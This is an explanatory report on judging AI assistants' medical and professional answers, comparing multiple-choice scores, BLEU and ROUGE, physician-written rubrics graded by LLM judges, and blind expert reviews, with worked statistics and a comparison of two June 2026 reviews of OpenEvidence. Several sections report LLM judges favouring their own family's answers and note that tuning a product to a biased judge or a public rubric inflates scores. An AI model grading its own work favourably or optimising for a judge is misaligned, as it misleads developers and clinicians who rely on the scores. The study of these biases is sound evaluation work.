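# Blind expert review and automated metrics for judging the answers of AI assistants

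## How can an AI assistant's answers be judged?

An AI assistant answers questions in free text using a large language model (LLM), a program that learns to produce text from very large collections of writing. ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant, while OpenEvidence is a specialised one that physicians in the United States consult during their work. Developers, buyers and regulators need to estimate how good the answers are, and there are two broad ways to do this. An automated metric is any score that a computer produces without a person reading the answer. In a blind expert review, specialists in the subject rate the answers without knowing which system produced them.

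Automated metrics are cheap and easy to repeat. Expert reviews draw on knowledge that is hard to write down, but they are slow, and experts disagree. A developer who changes a product every week has to test it every week, while a hospital choosing one product for all its physicians can wait a month for better evidence. Both have to decide which method to trust for a given decision and how many queries to use.

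### Why free text is hard to score

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), or the Real-POCQi review, reproduces a physician's question, "What routine laboratory tests should be monitored yearly following bariatric surgery?", and two AI systems' answers to it. Bariatric surgery is surgery on the stomach or gut to treat severe obesity. Patients absorb fewer nutrients afterwards, so they need blood tests for the rest of their lives.

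Both answers recommend yearly testing and name a blood count, iron, folate, vitamin B12, vitamin D, calcium and parathyroid hormone. They differ on zinc, copper and thiamine (vitamin B1). The fixed-list answer includes all three in every patient's yearly panel, while the case-by-case answer recommends testing thiamine only in patients with vomiting, poor intake or other risk factors, and zinc and copper mainly after operations that reduce absorption.

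Medical guidelines agree on some recommendations and differ on others. *Macronutrient, Micronutrient Supplementation and Monitoring for Patients on GLP-1 Agonists*, a review that compares national recommendations, reports that the American and British specialist societies both recommend yearly tests of vitamin B12 and vitamin D, while the British society makes testing for zinc, copper and vitamin A depend on which weight-loss operation the patient had. *British Obesity and Metabolic Surgery Society Guidelines* (O'Kane, Parretti and colleagues, 2020) grades each recommendation by the strength of its evidence, and some rest only on the clinical experience of the group that wrote them. A scoring method therefore has to accept answers that differ in wording, length and some of their content, and still detect one that omits a test the patient needs.

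### One question, five methods

The oldest solution is to have the assistant choose from a fixed set of answers. In a multiple-choice version of the bariatric question, it might have to pick the pair of tests that both societies recommend every year: vitamin B12 and vitamin D, amylase and lipase, cortisol and prolactin, or troponin and D-dimer. The assistant replies with a letter, and a program checks it against the answer key. A benchmark is a fixed set of such test questions with an agreed way of scoring, in this case the percentage of correct answers. With four options, guessing would earn 25%. The percentage measures how often the model recognises the right answer in a list, but a physician who types the question into a chat window needs the model to name the right tests without being given options, and to leave out tests that do not belong.

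A text-overlap metric counts the words that an assistant's free-form answer shares with a reference answer that a person wrote beforehand. The two best-known are BLEU, from machine translation, which mainly measures how much of the answer appears in the reference, and ROUGE, from summarisation, which mainly measures how much of the reference appears in the answer. Suppose the reference is "Measure vitamin B12 and vitamin D every year". The answer "Measure vitamin B12 and vitamin D every tenth year" contains all eight words of the reference and gets a ROUGE recall of 1.00, although it could leave a deficiency undetected for up to a decade. "Annual cobalamin and 25-hydroxyvitamin D levels" is correct, since cobalamin is another name for vitamin B12, but it shares only "and" and "D" with the reference and scores 0.25. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026) lists readability, coherence and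 relevance to the field among the qualities that such metrics miss.

Newer measures use a trained model to compare meaning instead of counting words, but they still need a reference answer, and the choice of reference affects the score. *The Challenges of Evaluating LLM Applications* (Abeysinghe and Circi, 2024) used one of these measures, BLEURT, to compare a chatbot's answers to 40 questions about education reports with answers written by an expert and by a novice. On questions that required applying the reports' content, the chatbot's answers scored 0.44 against the expert's answers and 0.24 against the novice's.

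A rubric replaces the reference text with a written list of criteria, usually with points attached. HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025, made this format common in medicine. Physicians write criteria for each conversation and give each one a value between −10 and +10, excluding zero, as *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out. An LLM judge, meaning a language model with instructions to grade, then receives the conversation, the answer and one criterion at a time, and returns "met" or "not met". The score is the sum of the points for all criteria met, divided by the highest total the positive criteria allow. A small rubric for the bariatric question could look like this:

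| Criterion | Points | Fixed-list answer | Case-by-case answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names vitamin B12 and vitamin D as yearly tests | +10 | met | met |
| Names ferritin and folate as yearly tests | +6 | met | met |
| Ties zinc and copper to the type of operation | +4 | not met | met |
| States that testing can stop after a few years | −8 | not met | not met |
| Score | | 16/20 = 0.80 | 20/20 = 1.00 |

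The case-by-case answer scores higher here because of the third line. If the rubric's author had instead given those four points for including zinc and copper in every patient's panel, the two scores would have been reversed. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), which adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan, reports a real case of this. One model's answer about chest pain told the user to call 119, the Japanese ambulance number. The answer scored 0.51 under a rubric that software had translated into Japanese but that still required Brazilian emergency numbers, and 0.84 after physicians revised the rubric.

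An LLM judge can also work without a rubric, by scoring an answer out of five or choosing between two answers. Several judges together form a panel.

Experts can also rate answers one at a time. In the NYU review, published by Krithik Vishwanath and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, physicians used a scale from 1 to 4. They rated clinical correctness, clarity, completeness and the avoidance of harm, according to *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026). A physician might give the fixed-list answer a 4 for correctness but a 3 for completeness, because it omits vitamin A. Other studies use longer scales or more criteria. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026), panels of Kenyan physicians rated answers from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria. Such ratings measure absolute quality,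 so a buyer can see whether answers are good enough to use. However, one physician's 3 may be another's 4, and good systems tend to get similar scores near the top of the scale.

In a pairwise comparison, an expert sees two answers to the same question and says which is better. The physicians in the Real-POCQi review chose among five options, from "A is much better" through "about equal" to "B is much better", and rated accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness separately. The win difference is the share of comparisons a system wins minus the share it loses. A system that wins 45 of 100 comparisons, loses 25 and ties 30 has a win difference of +20 percentage points. The win difference ranks systems against each other but doesn't measure how good each one is, so a system that wins every comparison could still be unsafe.

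Reviewers can also give one model the highest average rating but choose another model's answers as the best more often. In *Four general-purpose large language models*, a study of twenty questions on knee replacement, three surgeons gave all four models average ratings between 4.62 and 4.77 out of 5. Gemini 2.5 had the highest average, but when the surgeons picked the best answer to each question, they picked Claude 4's most often.

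Some evidence suggests that comparisons pick up finer differences than rubric scores do. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prompted a model to write legal documents at three levels of quality, and asked practising lawyers either to score them with rubrics or to compare them in pairs. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the intended order, the comparisons reached 0.908 and the rubric scores 0.150. But the better documents were also longer. After 300 further comparisons with the lengths reversed, Yang and colleagues estimated that about two thirds of the above-chance preference for better documents was associated with length. It is hard to tell how much of that is bias, since careful legal work often takes more words.

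### Money and time

Most of a benchmark's cost comes at the start. For *LLMEval-Fair* (2025), 38 experts prepared and cleaned the data for a total of $48,700. Once the questions and answer key exist, scoring another model's answers costs almost nothing.

Rubrics require an expert's time for every question. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians took an average of 17.7 minutes for each rubric that passed review, or about $29.50 at $100 an hour. A model wrote a rubric for two cents. Hisada and colleagues started from existing rubrics and still planned an hour of physicians' time per case, at about 11,000 yen. Grading is cheap once the rubric exists. The commercial judge models they tried cost between $0.0008 and $0.006 per criterion, or about one to eight cents per answer with roughly 13 criteria per case.

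Human review must be repeated, at the same cost, each time the product changes. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* took a median of 4.73 minutes for a rubric score and 1.92 minutes for a comparison. They made just over 3,000 judgements in 242 hours, which Yang and colleagues valued at $48,500, or around $16 per judgement. The physicians in the Real-POCQi review took a median of 127 seconds per comparison. At that pace, three physicians who each compared one pair of answers for each of 100 questions would spend about eleven hours in total. An LLM judge with a rubric would grade 100 answers for $1 to $8.

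These figures depend heavily on the task and the pay. In *ProMedical* (2026), physicians took about 30 minutes to make a comparison with detailed rubric checks and received $4 for it. *Metric Match* (2026) puts the labour of an expert oncologist at up to $500 an hour. In practice, teams mix methods to save expert time. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a teaching chatbot. The team combined expert input, the developers' own judgement and an LLM judge, and the experts grew tired of the repetitive work.

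### Blinding, random order and independent rating

Three precautions are common in expert reviews. One is blinding, which hides from the reviewers which system wrote an answer, so that a brand's reputation cannot influence the rating. Headings, bullet points and citation styles can also reveal the system, so Feng and colleagues displayed both answers in identical formatting and left out the citations in their main analysis.

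When the order is randomised, chance decides which answer appears as A and which as B. Some reviewers tend to prefer the answer they read first. Randomising the order makes this habit favour each system about equally often, so it adds noise to the result rather than bias.

In independent rating, each reviewer gives a verdict before seeing anyone else's. Otherwise a senior colleague's opinion can sway the others, and their agreement would then be no evidence about the answer. Reports do not always distinguish independent rating from blind review. *ProMedical*, for example, calls its procedure double-blind review but describes independent assessment.

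### Three statistics

Independent ratings make it possible to measure inter-rater agreement, that is, how often or how closely reviewers give the same answer the same rating. The raw percentage flatters reviewers when nearly all answers are good, since two people who approve almost everything will agree most of the time without reading closely. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

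Suppose two physicians judge the same 100 answers. They agree that 85 are acceptable and that 5 are not. They disagree on the other 10, with each physician accepting 5 that the other rejects. Observed agreement is therefore 0.90. Each physician accepted 90 answers and rejected 10, so by chance they would both accept 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the answers and both reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Chance agreement is 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

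Kappa and raw percentage agreement can rank two sets of ratings differently. In a study by Hisada and colleagues, pairs of physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 verdicts, well below the 90% in the example, but their kappa of 0.51 was higher than the example's. About half of the criteria were met, so chance agreement was only about 50%. For scales with several steps, weighted kappa counts a near miss, such as a 3 against a 4, as partial agreement.

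Kendall's tau measures agreement between two rankings, for example physicians' ranking of some AI systems and an LLM judge's. It is the number of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. Hisada and colleagues ranked 18 models with the machine-translated rubrics and again with the revised ones. Of the 153 pairs, 139 kept their order and 14 switched, which gives a tau of 125/153, or 0.817. Tau is a coarse measure when there are only four systems, because they form just six pairs and a single swap of neighbours lowers it from 1 to 0.67.

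Each of these numbers would be somewhat different with other questions. A 95% confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. One such method is the bootstrap, in which a computer repeatedly draws a new sample of cases from the original ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result each time. Hisada and colleagues did this 2,000 times with their 79 cases and got an interval of 0.699 to 0.909 around the tau of 0.817. The interval reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of cases, so it would not widen if all the rubrics shared a mistake.

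## What do automated metrics measure, and how closely do they match expert judgement?

Automated metrics range from word counts to language models that imitate an expert reviewer. Each is useful only to the extent that its scores rise and fall with an expert's judgement of quality.

### Text overlap

BLEU splits an answer into runs of one, two, three and four consecutive words. For each length it calculates the share of those runs that also occur in the reference (p1 to p4). A repeated word counts only as often as it occurs in the reference. The score is the geometric mean of the four shares, multiplied by a brevity penalty (BP):

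BLEU = BP × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)

The brevity penalty (BP) is 1 when the answer is at least as long as the reference, and exp(1 − reference length / answer length) when it is shorter. Without the penalty, a four-word fragment of the reference would get a perfect score.

In the vitamin example, the reference is "Measure vitamin B12 and vitamin D every year". The dangerous answer changes the ending to "every tenth year". The reference contains eight of this answer's nine words, six of its eight pairs of consecutive words, five of its seven triples and four of its six runs of four, so its BLEU score is 0.75, which many papers would write as 75. The correct answer "Annual cobalamin and 25-hydroxyvitamin D levels" scores 0 because it shares no two consecutive words with the reference.

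ROUGE has several versions. The simplest counts single words, while ROUGE-L looks for the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing the length of that sequence by the length of the reference gives recall, and dividing it by the length of the answer gives precision. The usual score, F1, combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

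The dangerous answer has a recall of 8/8 and a precision of 8/9, so its F1 is 0.94. The correct answer has a recall of 2/8 and a precision of 2/6, so its F1 is 0.29.

*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir et al., 2026) tested BLEU and ROUGE on business advice. Forty-seven professionals wrote 413 tasks based on cases from their own careers, and experts graded six models' answers without knowing which model had written each one. For 32 of the tasks, an expert also wrote an ideal answer as the reference. The correlation with the experts' rubric scores was 0.27 for BLEU and 0.37 for ROUGE, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in the experts' scores that each metric accounts for, about 7% for BLEU and 14% for ROUGE.

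The metrics were no better at ranking the models. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 all scored 3.5 out of 100 on BLEU and 0.41 on ROUGE, although the experts rated them 3.78, 3.57 and 3.30 out of 5. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest BLEU score but came third with the experts. Mistral Large, the weakest model, did come last on both metrics.

A high overlap score doesn't rule out a serious mistake. *Beyond BLEU* (Nainia, Vignes-Lebbe and colleagues, 2025) compared metric scores with human ratings of answers about plants and found that some high-scoring answers had critical factual errors or omissions.

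Requiring an exact match with the reference is stricter still, and it rejects many correct answers. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, had five models fill in the gaps in German medical flashcards. For 3,040 of the 3,800 questions in their benchmark, MedQADE, no model reproduced the reference answer word for word, yet physicians accepted 59% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers to those questions.

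Overlap scores are still useful because they cost almost nothing and a sudden fall can alert a developer that a product has started returning empty or garbled answers.

### Multiple choice

A multiple-choice test avoids the problem of wording. Anyone with the questions and the answer key can repeat the test, and the same answers always get the same score.

However, a model's score on a multiple-choice test depends on seeing the answer options. Philipp and colleagues cite a study by Singh and co-workers in which the performance of medical language models fell by about 39% when the same questions were asked without options. A model can often rule out three implausible options without being able to produce the right answer itself.

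Contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data, can also distort scores. Developers train models on text from the internet, where popular benchmarks and their answers are freely available. A model trained on a question may reproduce the answer without being able to solve a similar problem. Arnal and colleagues point out that this makes it unclear how much of a newer model's higher score comes from better ability and how much from memory. Outsiders can rarely check, because few developers publish their training data.

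Benchmark creators can keep their questions secret so that models aren't trained on them, but then others can't check the questions. They can also use recent questions. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) limits a programming benchmark to problems from after 4 January 2025, but this protection stops working as developers train models on later data. Once a free-text benchmark's rubrics are public, a developer can also train a model to satisfy the criteria.

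A test also becomes less useful for comparing models when they answer nearly every question correctly, as the best models now do on many older examination-style benchmarks. If two models score 96% and 97% on a test of 1,000 questions, they differ by ten questions, and each score has a margin of error of just over one percentage point. A few mistakes in the answer key could reverse their order.

### HealthBench and its judge

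HealthBench, OpenAI's rubric-based benchmark, contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, about ten per conversation. According to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), the project involved 262 physicians. The benchmark's standard judge is OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

OpenAI compared this judge with physicians, using 60,896 physician verdicts on 29,511 cases. Each case pairs one answer with one criterion. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

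The physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a judge that always replied "met" would agree with them 77% of the time. HealthBench therefore uses macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" verdicts, with the physicians' verdicts as the reference. That judge would get an F1 of 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met", so its macro F1 would be only 0.44. For the same reason, *MAM-AI* (2026), a study of a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, examined how often each candidate judge caught the criteria that physicians had marked as not met.

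As a judge, GPT-4.1 reached a macro F1 of 0.709. It agreed with physicians 55% to 75% of the time, depending on the topic, the same range as between physicians. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that the judge matched or exceeded the average physician's agreement in five of seven themes and was never in the bottom third.

Later checks were a little less favourable. On 52 HealthBench conversations, Hisada and colleagues measured F1 scores of 0.667 to 0.674 between their judges and the physicians, compared with 0.728 among the physicians. Agreement also depends on the judge's instructions. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) gave a panel of five recent models either HealthBench's official grading prompt or the guidelines for its human annotators, and macro F1 was 0.062 lower with the official prompt. A published agreement figure therefore applies to one combination of judge, prompt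 and criteria, and a developer who changes any of them needs to measure agreement again.

The choice of judge can matter very little when the criteria are fixed. *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online consultations, had three models from different companies and a panel of physicians grade the same answers to 200 cases. The average scores the three models gave differed by less than 3%, and each model's grades matched the physicians' about as closely as they matched the other models'.

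### Circularity and self-preference

OpenAI built HealthBench, supplies the model that judges the answers, and uses the benchmark to test its own products. This can raise the company's scores in several ways. The conversations may suit the style of its models, and its training methods may lead the judge to favour the same kinds of answer that the tested model has learned to produce. The judge may also recognise and favour text from models in its own family, a tendency known as self-preference. The judge only decides whether an answer meets each of the physicians' criteria, which limits its discretion but doesn't remove it.

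Self-preference is hard to measure because a model that rates its own answers highly may be right. Pombal and colleagues therefore used two sets of tasks whose answers a program can check, one of instructions such as "no commas" and one of programming problems with automatic tests. Twelve models predicted whether answers would pass. For each model, the researchers divided the rate at which it wrongly passed its own failed answers by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

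On the programming problems, GPT-5 had a ratio of 20, although it was the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. When Pombal and colleagues compared answers of similar difficulty, the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four difficulty groups. This suggests that the ratio is high not only because GPT-5 fails mainly on hard problems, where any judge would struggle to see the mistake. On the simple instructions, most ratios were slightly above 1, but only two were clearly above 1.

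For HealthBench, where no program can determine the right verdict, they used the majority vote of five models from different families as the reference. Compared with that vote, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 extra points out of 100, and the small model Gemma 3 4B gave itself almost 11. Llama models showed no such preference. These figures measure disagreement with other models and might be different if physicians' verdicts were the reference. Still, a few points can decide the order of the leading models. The bias was stronger for criteria about communication and emergency referrals, and for criteria that deduct points.

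A panel of judges from different companies reduced self-preference in the tests with known answers, but did not eliminate it. Hisada and colleagues use a simpler safeguard in their protocol, also reporting a model's rank under a second judge when the model and the first judge come from the same developer.

### How LLM judges compare with experts

In MedQADE, ten physicians and nine LLM judges marked answers from five models as correct or incorrect, or abstained. The physicians saw the flashcard's answer as guidance, and the judges' prompt mirrored the physicians' screen. All ten physicians rated the answers to a core set of 200 questions. Two physicians rated the answers to each remaining question, and a tenth physician stepped in when they disagreed.

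Philipp and colleagues measured how well a typical physician matches the consensus by comparing each physician's verdicts with the majority of the other nine. The average kappa was 0.709. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.694 against the majority of all ten, while the other eight judges ranged from 0.327 to 0.616. Pairs of physicians agreed less, with an average kappa of 0.612, because a majority vote reduces the effect of individual slips. Comparing the judge's 0.694 with 0.612 would therefore wrongly suggest that it had beaten the physicians.

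Despite the good agreement, the model judges had two weaknesses. Five of them had also written answers, and four of those five marked their own answers correct 8 to 16 percentage points more often than judges from other model families did. The judges also rarely abstained, while the median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash gave a definite verdict on all 19,000 answers, so readers could not tell which of its verdicts were guesses.

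In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Model Response Concordance with Human Specialist Responses*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) used 40 real cases in which a physician at Stanford had asked a specialist for written advice. GPT-4.1 answered the same questions, and three physicians decided whether each AI answer agreed with the specialist's. The best automated judge, DeepSeek R1, had a kappa of 0.75 with the physicians' majority vote. The physicians' kappas with that vote were 0.69, 0.69 and 0.90, but these were inflated because each physician's vote was part of the majority. With only 40 cases, the confidence interval for DeepSeek R1's kappa ran from 0.47 to 0.90.

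The same study tried a more mechanical method, in which a model broke each AI answer into about 25 claims and checked each against the specialist's reply. Its kappa was only 0.40. Almost half of the claims were about things the specialist had not mentioned. The physicians explained that they usually based their verdict on one or two key points, such as whether to start a new drug, whereas the method gave every claim the same weight.

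OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on longer pieces of work, using tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. For 220 of these tasks, experts in the same occupation compared unlabelled work by models and professionals, taking more than an hour for each comparison. The experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. An automated grader that OpenAI had trained to imitate them agreed with them 66% of the time.

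The gap of five percentage points is proportionally larger when agreement is measured from chance. If there were no ties, tossing a coin would produce 50% agreement, so the experts were 21 points above chance and the grader 16. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader had no internet access, could run only one programming language and had trouble with sounds other than speech. They still recommend expert comparison and do not regard the grader as a full substitute.

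In *EuroExec*, the judge model's rankings matched the experts' rankings more closely than the two experts' rankings matched each other. Two experts graded every answer, and their rankings of the six models' answers to a task had an average Kendall's tau of 0.34. The judge was DeepSeek v4-Pro, which came from none of the companies whose models were tested. Its rankings had a tau of 0.47 with those of individual experts and 0.54 with the experts' average. It also ranked the six models in the same overall order as the experts.

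But the judge exaggerated the differences between the models. The experts' average scores ran from 3.04 to 4.14 out of 5, and the judge's from 2.72 to 4.54. The experts scored the weakest model just above the study's pass mark of 3 on average, and the judge scored it below. Arnal and colleagues consider the judge's higher correlation an artefact of these more extreme scores. But stretching a scale can't by itself raise Kendall's tau, because tau depends only on the order of the scores. The judge may also have been more consistent than a single expert. A consistent rater tends to match each of two erratic raters better than they match each other.

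The judges in the Real-POCQi review did much worse. Feng and colleagues gave GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 the same pairs of answers that the physicians had compared, with the same five questions about each pair and no reference answer. The answers each model graded included its own. Averaged over the five criteria, tau between each judge's ranking of the four systems and the physicians' ranking was −0.200 for GPT-5.5, 0.467 for Gemini, 0.267 for Claude and −0.067 for a panel of all three.

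With six pairs of systems, a tau of 0.467 means the judge ordered an average of 4.4 pairs as the physicians did, and a tau of −0.200 means 2.4 pairs. A random order would match on three pairs on average. Part of the mismatch comes from the physicians' ratings, which barely separated Claude from Gemini on accuracy, so any judge could have ordered that pair differently by chance.

Feng and colleagues report that the judges generally chose the same winner as the physicians, the specialised tool OpenEvidence. GPT-5.5 and the panel must each have chosen a different winner on at least one criterion, because their average taus were negative. A judge that chooses the physicians' winner has at least three of the six pairs in the same order as they do, so its tau can't fall below zero. GPT-5.5 showed marked self-preference, especially on accuracy and clinical usefulness. Like the judge in *EuroExec*,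 the models reported larger differences between systems than the experts did.

### Why the results differ

The studies use different measures, so the figures below are comparable only within a row.

| Study | The judge's task | Judge with experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philipp and colleagues | Decide whether a short answer is correct | kappa 0.694 | kappa 0.709 |
| Wu and colleagues | Decide whether an answer agrees with a specialist's | kappa 0.75 | kappa 0.69 to 0.90 |
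| Hisada and colleagues | Decide whether an answer meets one criterion | F1 0.667 to 0.674 | F1 0.728 |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Choose the better piece of work | 66% | 71% |
| Arnal and colleagues | Rank six long answers | tau 0.47 | tau 0.34 |
| Feng and colleagues | Compare two answers, to rank four systems | tau −0.200 to 0.467 | no equivalent figure |

Checking an answer against a reference is easier than comparing two good answers. If the reference answer is "vitamin B12" and the model wrote "cobalamin", the judge only needs to know that they are the same substance. But if one answer recommends testing every patient for zinc and another recommends testing only some, the judge has to decide without a reference answer which policy is better, how much the difference matters, and whether a clearer layout makes up for it.

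In Wu and colleagues' study, physicians agreed reasonably well on whether an AI answer matched the specialist's. When it did, the same physicians also said which of the two answers they preferred, and their agreement on this was slightly worse than chance, with a kappa of −0.12 over 11 cases. One physician preferred the AI's answer in 82% of cases and another in 13%. One liked the AI's clear structure, while another valued the specialists' attention to insurance and to the patient's heart tracing. An LLM judge could not have matched all of the physicians' preferences, because they disagreed with one another.

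The spread in answer quality also affects how closely a judge matches experts. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians mostly agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers, but disagreed on those in between. The five models in MedQADE answered between 18% and 66% of the questions correctly, so many of their answers were wrong. The best and worst models in *EuroExec* were more than a full point apart on a five-point scale. A judge that does well on answers this varied may still fail to distinguish between leading products whose answers are all fairly good, which is the comparison a buyer usually needs.

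### Equal agreement can hide different errors

An LLM judge can agree with experts as often as they agree with each other and still give the wrong result. Suppose one expert compares products A and B on 100 questions and prefers each 50 times. A second expert disagrees on 30 questions, switching 15 verdicts from A to B and 15 from B to A, so the total is still 50 to 50. An LLM judge also disagrees with the first expert on 30 questions, but it is biased towards A's longer answers. It switches 25 verdicts to A and only 5 to B, which makes the total 70 to 30 in A's favour.

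The second expert and the judge each agree with the first expert 70% of the time, yet the second expert's ratings give a tie and the judge's give A a win difference of +40 points. More questions would reduce the effect of the experts' scattered disagreements but would only make the judge's wrong result look more certain.

Errors caused by self-preference all favour the same product. A developer checking an automated judge should therefore look at which answers it favours when it disagrees with experts, as well as how often it disagrees, separately for each product and for long and short answers.

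In the Real-POCQi review, experts and judges agreed most closely on completeness, where both tended to prefer the longer answer. As with the lawyers' comparisons in *JudgmentBench*, agreement alone can't show how much of that preference is bias. In MedQADE, the physicians and the judges all worked with the same flashcards, so if a flashcard was out of date, they could all have accepted the same wrong answer, which would have raised kappa.

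Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different companies shared errors about as much as judges from the same company. A plausible reason, given in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), is that developers train their models on overlapping text and with similar aims, so the models can agree closely while all missing something people care about. In MedQADE, the best combination of five judges improved on the best single judge by only 0.001 in kappa.

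Han and Kim tested whether automated judges agree more with human experts when they agree more with each other. They found the parts of a rubric on which five judges disagreed most, had a model rewrite those parts more clearly, and ran the judges again. For summaries of news articles, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that handles several raters at once. The judges' agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On HealthBench, neither kind of agreement improved.

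### What automation does well

Han and Kim's experiment also shows why developers use LLM judges anyway. The judges completed 129,770 gradings in just under 24 hours for $237, or about a fifth of a cent each. One physician would have needed almost 4,600 hours at 127 seconds per grading, the median time for a comparison in the Real-POCQi review.

At that price, a developer can test an assistant on thousands of questions instead of a hundred. A larger test can include rare diseases and unusual requests that a small sample would probably miss, and it can measure performance separately for each type of question. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, used a judge calibrated with physicians' ratings to grade 3,040 second opinions on difficult medical cases, so they could compare eight models, each with two ways of structuring the report, on the same 190 cases.

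Speed matters most when the product keeps changing, and an expert review can be hard to extend, whatever the budget. Arnal and colleagues' experts spent more than 4,000 hours on six models, and adding a seventh later becomes harder as the team loses touch with the original reviewers. New reviewers might be stricter or more lenient, so their scores would not be directly comparable. An LLM judge can grade the old and new versions on the same day under the same instructions.

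A biased judge can still be useful for retesting a product after an update. If it scores the product four points too high both before and after, the change in score is still correct. This works only while the bias stays the same. A developer who keeps whichever version scores higher will gradually select for the judge's biases. If the judge gives longer answers higher scores, the answers will grow longer and the scores will rise whether or not users benefit.

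Automated judges don't always give the same scores when they grade the same material again. Han and Kim had judges repeat their grading several times. Claude Haiku 4.5, with its randomness setting at zero, gave almost identical results each time, while GPT-6 Luna had a run-to-run disagreement of 0.246 on the news summaries, where 0 would mean identical results. A company can also alter or withdraw a commercial model, after which nobody can reproduce the old scores. *MAM-AI* used an openly available model, gpt-oss-120b, on the team's own hardware, partly so that the team could repeat the grading at any time without paying for each call. The team found that this judge was slightly stricter than the physicians, so readers know that its scores are more likely to be too harsh than too lenient.

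## Why did two blind expert reviews reach opposite conclusions?

In June 2026, two research groups published blind reviews that compared OpenEvidence with general-purpose models on questions physicians had asked at work. Physicians in the NYU review gave the general-purpose models higher scores, while those in the Real-POCQi review preferred OpenEvidence. The groups took these questions from different products, which probably explains part of the disagreement. It can't explain all of it, because they also got opposite results on questions from the same public benchmark.

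### From benchmark study to blind review

The team at NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York, began its study with automated metrics alone. In *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared three general-purpose models with two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. UpToDate Expert AI comes from Wolters Kluwer, the publisher of the medical reference UpToDate. Both tools search medical texts and base their answers on what they find.

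Each system answered 500 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a benchmark in the style of the US medical licensing examination, and 500 single-message prompts from HealthBench. GPT-4.1 scored all the answers.

| System | MedQA | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.2% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.6% | 90.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.4% | 87.7% |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 75.2% |

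The clinical tools came last on both tests. On MedQA the gap was small, and OpenEvidence's score was statistically indistinguishable from Claude's. On HealthBench both tools scored more than 12 points below Claude.

The team submitted the study to *Nature Medicine*, which later published the referees' reports and the team's replies in a *Peer Review File*. One referee objected that testing an OpenAI model with OpenAI's own benchmark and judge was circular. The referee also warned of possible contamination, since both sets of questions were public, and noted that the study had no blinded physician evaluation, "even on a subset of responses". The editor listed a blinded evaluation by clinicians among the most important changes for the revision.

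The team then drew 100 anonymised queries that clinicians had entered into the hospital's own GPT service during routine care. Nobody had published these queries, which ruled out contamination. The team gave them to newer versions of the three general-purpose models, to the two clinical tools, and to Google's AI Overview, the automatic summary shown with its search results. The AI Overview was the baseline because any physician can get one for free.

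Twelve US physicians rated the answers without knowing which system had written them. Each answer went to three of them, chosen at random, for a total of 1,800 sets of ratings (100 × 6 × 3). The physicians scored correctness, completeness, safety and clarity from 1 to 4, and marked any harmful or invented content.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest mean score, 3.62 out of 4, followed by GPT-5.2 with 3.54 and Claude Opus 4.6 with 3.52. Google's AI Overview scored 3.27, OpenEvidence 3.24 and UpToDate Expert AI 3.17. All the statistically significant differences were between the three general-purpose models and the other three systems. Each of the twelve physicians also ranked the general-purpose models above the clinical tools. But every system averaged more than 3, and the physicians found no significant difference in how often the systems produced harmful or invented content.

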